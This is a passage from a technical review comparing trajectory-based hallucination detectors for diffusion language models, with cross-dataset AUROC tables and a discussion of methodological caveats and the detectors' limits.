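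The ranking among the trajectory detectors is less certain. Qian and colleagues split the data differently from Chang and colleagues and used a different judge, GPT-4o-mini. Yet their figures for TraceDet and every older detector match those in the TraceDet paper to the last decimal. They apparently copied the published scores instead of running the detectors on their own test questions. The same figures appear in the DeMTS and TRE papers. DynHD's lead over TraceDet may therefore partly reflect different questions, training data or labels.

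DeMTS beats DynHD in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and number of steps, by about three points on average. But Zhang and colleagues tested on only 200 answers per dataset. If half of them were false, an AUROC of 85% would have a margin of error of roughly five points either way. Three researchers, Yanyu Qian, Yue Tan and Yixin Liu, co-wrote all three later papers, so the comparisons among these detectors aren't independent.

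### Questions from an unseen dataset

A detector trained to spot errors in one kind of question may fail on another. This table shows AUROC, in per cent, for a detector trained on questions from one dataset and tested on questions from another.

| Trained on | Tested on | TraceDet | DynHD | DeMTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 73.1 | 85.4 | 82.2 |
| TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | 61.5 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
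| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 57.4 | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| HotpotQA | CommonsenseQA | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA | 74.8 | 73.6 | 74.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA | 66.2 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| Average | | 66.3 | 72.9 | 73.5 |

DeMTS falls from about 87% on familiar questions to 73.5% on unfamiliar ones, and its lead over DynHD nearly disappears. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that DynHD may adapt poorly to new subjects because it learns the expected path from true answers in the same domain.

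TRE scored above 80% on average without training, so it looks like the better choice for an operator whose questions differ from the available training data. This advantage may be somewhat smaller in practice, because Weng and colleagues chose the formula after studying entropy patterns in the same three datasets. An operator would also need some labelled answers to decide which TRE score should trigger an alarm.

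### Detecting an error before generation ends

All four detectors, as published, score the complete trajectory, and much of the evidence appears late in it. DynHD gives most of its weight to the final steps. In the TRE experiments, true and false answers had similar entropies early in the run but separated sharply near the end. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model settles the general structure first and specific names later.

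An operator could still use TRE as a running total. Entropy is never negative, so once the total passes the alarm threshold, it stays above it. But in the example where the city has an entropy of 0.9, the total is only 0.1 after three steps and reaches 1.0 at the fourth, when the answer is complete. The operator could then withhold the answer but would not save any computation. Early exit could make detection harder by removing some of the late steps.

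None of the four papers tests DiffusionGemma, which would be harder to monitor this way. It uses only about 12 steps per block, so each position has a much shorter history. Its accepted tokens can also change, so TRE would need a rule for which acceptance to count. The closest existing evidence is discouraging, since Asaria and colleagues found that low entropy at acceptance didn't predict correct answers to factual questions.

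### Where the detectors may fail

These detectors measure uncertainty, which is only indirectly related to truth. If a model has learned a falsehood well, its entropy may fall as smoothly as it does for a fact. The Philadelphia answer stayed the same throughout, so a detector would need some other irregularity to catch it. Chang and colleagues give examples of such persistent errors but don't report how common they are or how many TraceDet catches. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that TRE may work poorly when uncertainty is a poor guide to correctness.

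A detector that treats changes in the answer as a warning sign might also make the opposite mistake and flag a useful correction. A model's answer can shift back and forth before it reaches the right one, as DiffusionGemma's did in the squares example.

Some of the errors in the tests are also garbled words. Asked which hill in ancient Rome held the Caesars' main residences, one model wrote "Palatine" in its drafts and "Palat Hill" in the finished answer. Chang and colleagues list this as a hallucination. Flagging the answer is useful, but the flag shows that the model had trouble with the spelling. A detector that is good at finding such cases may be worse at finding well-written falsehoods.

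The tests mostly cover short factual answers from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues say they haven't tested uses such as long summaries, conversations, mathematics and code. Each detector gives one score to the whole answer, so it could flag a page of text without showing which sentence is false. Longer texts would also contain more harmless uncertainty, for example where several phrasings would work equally well.

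All four detectors need the model's probabilities, or at least the entropies, at every step. Anyone who runs LLaDA or Dream can record these, but customers of a closed model such as Mercury can't if they receive only finished text. The provider would then have to run the detector or release the entropies.
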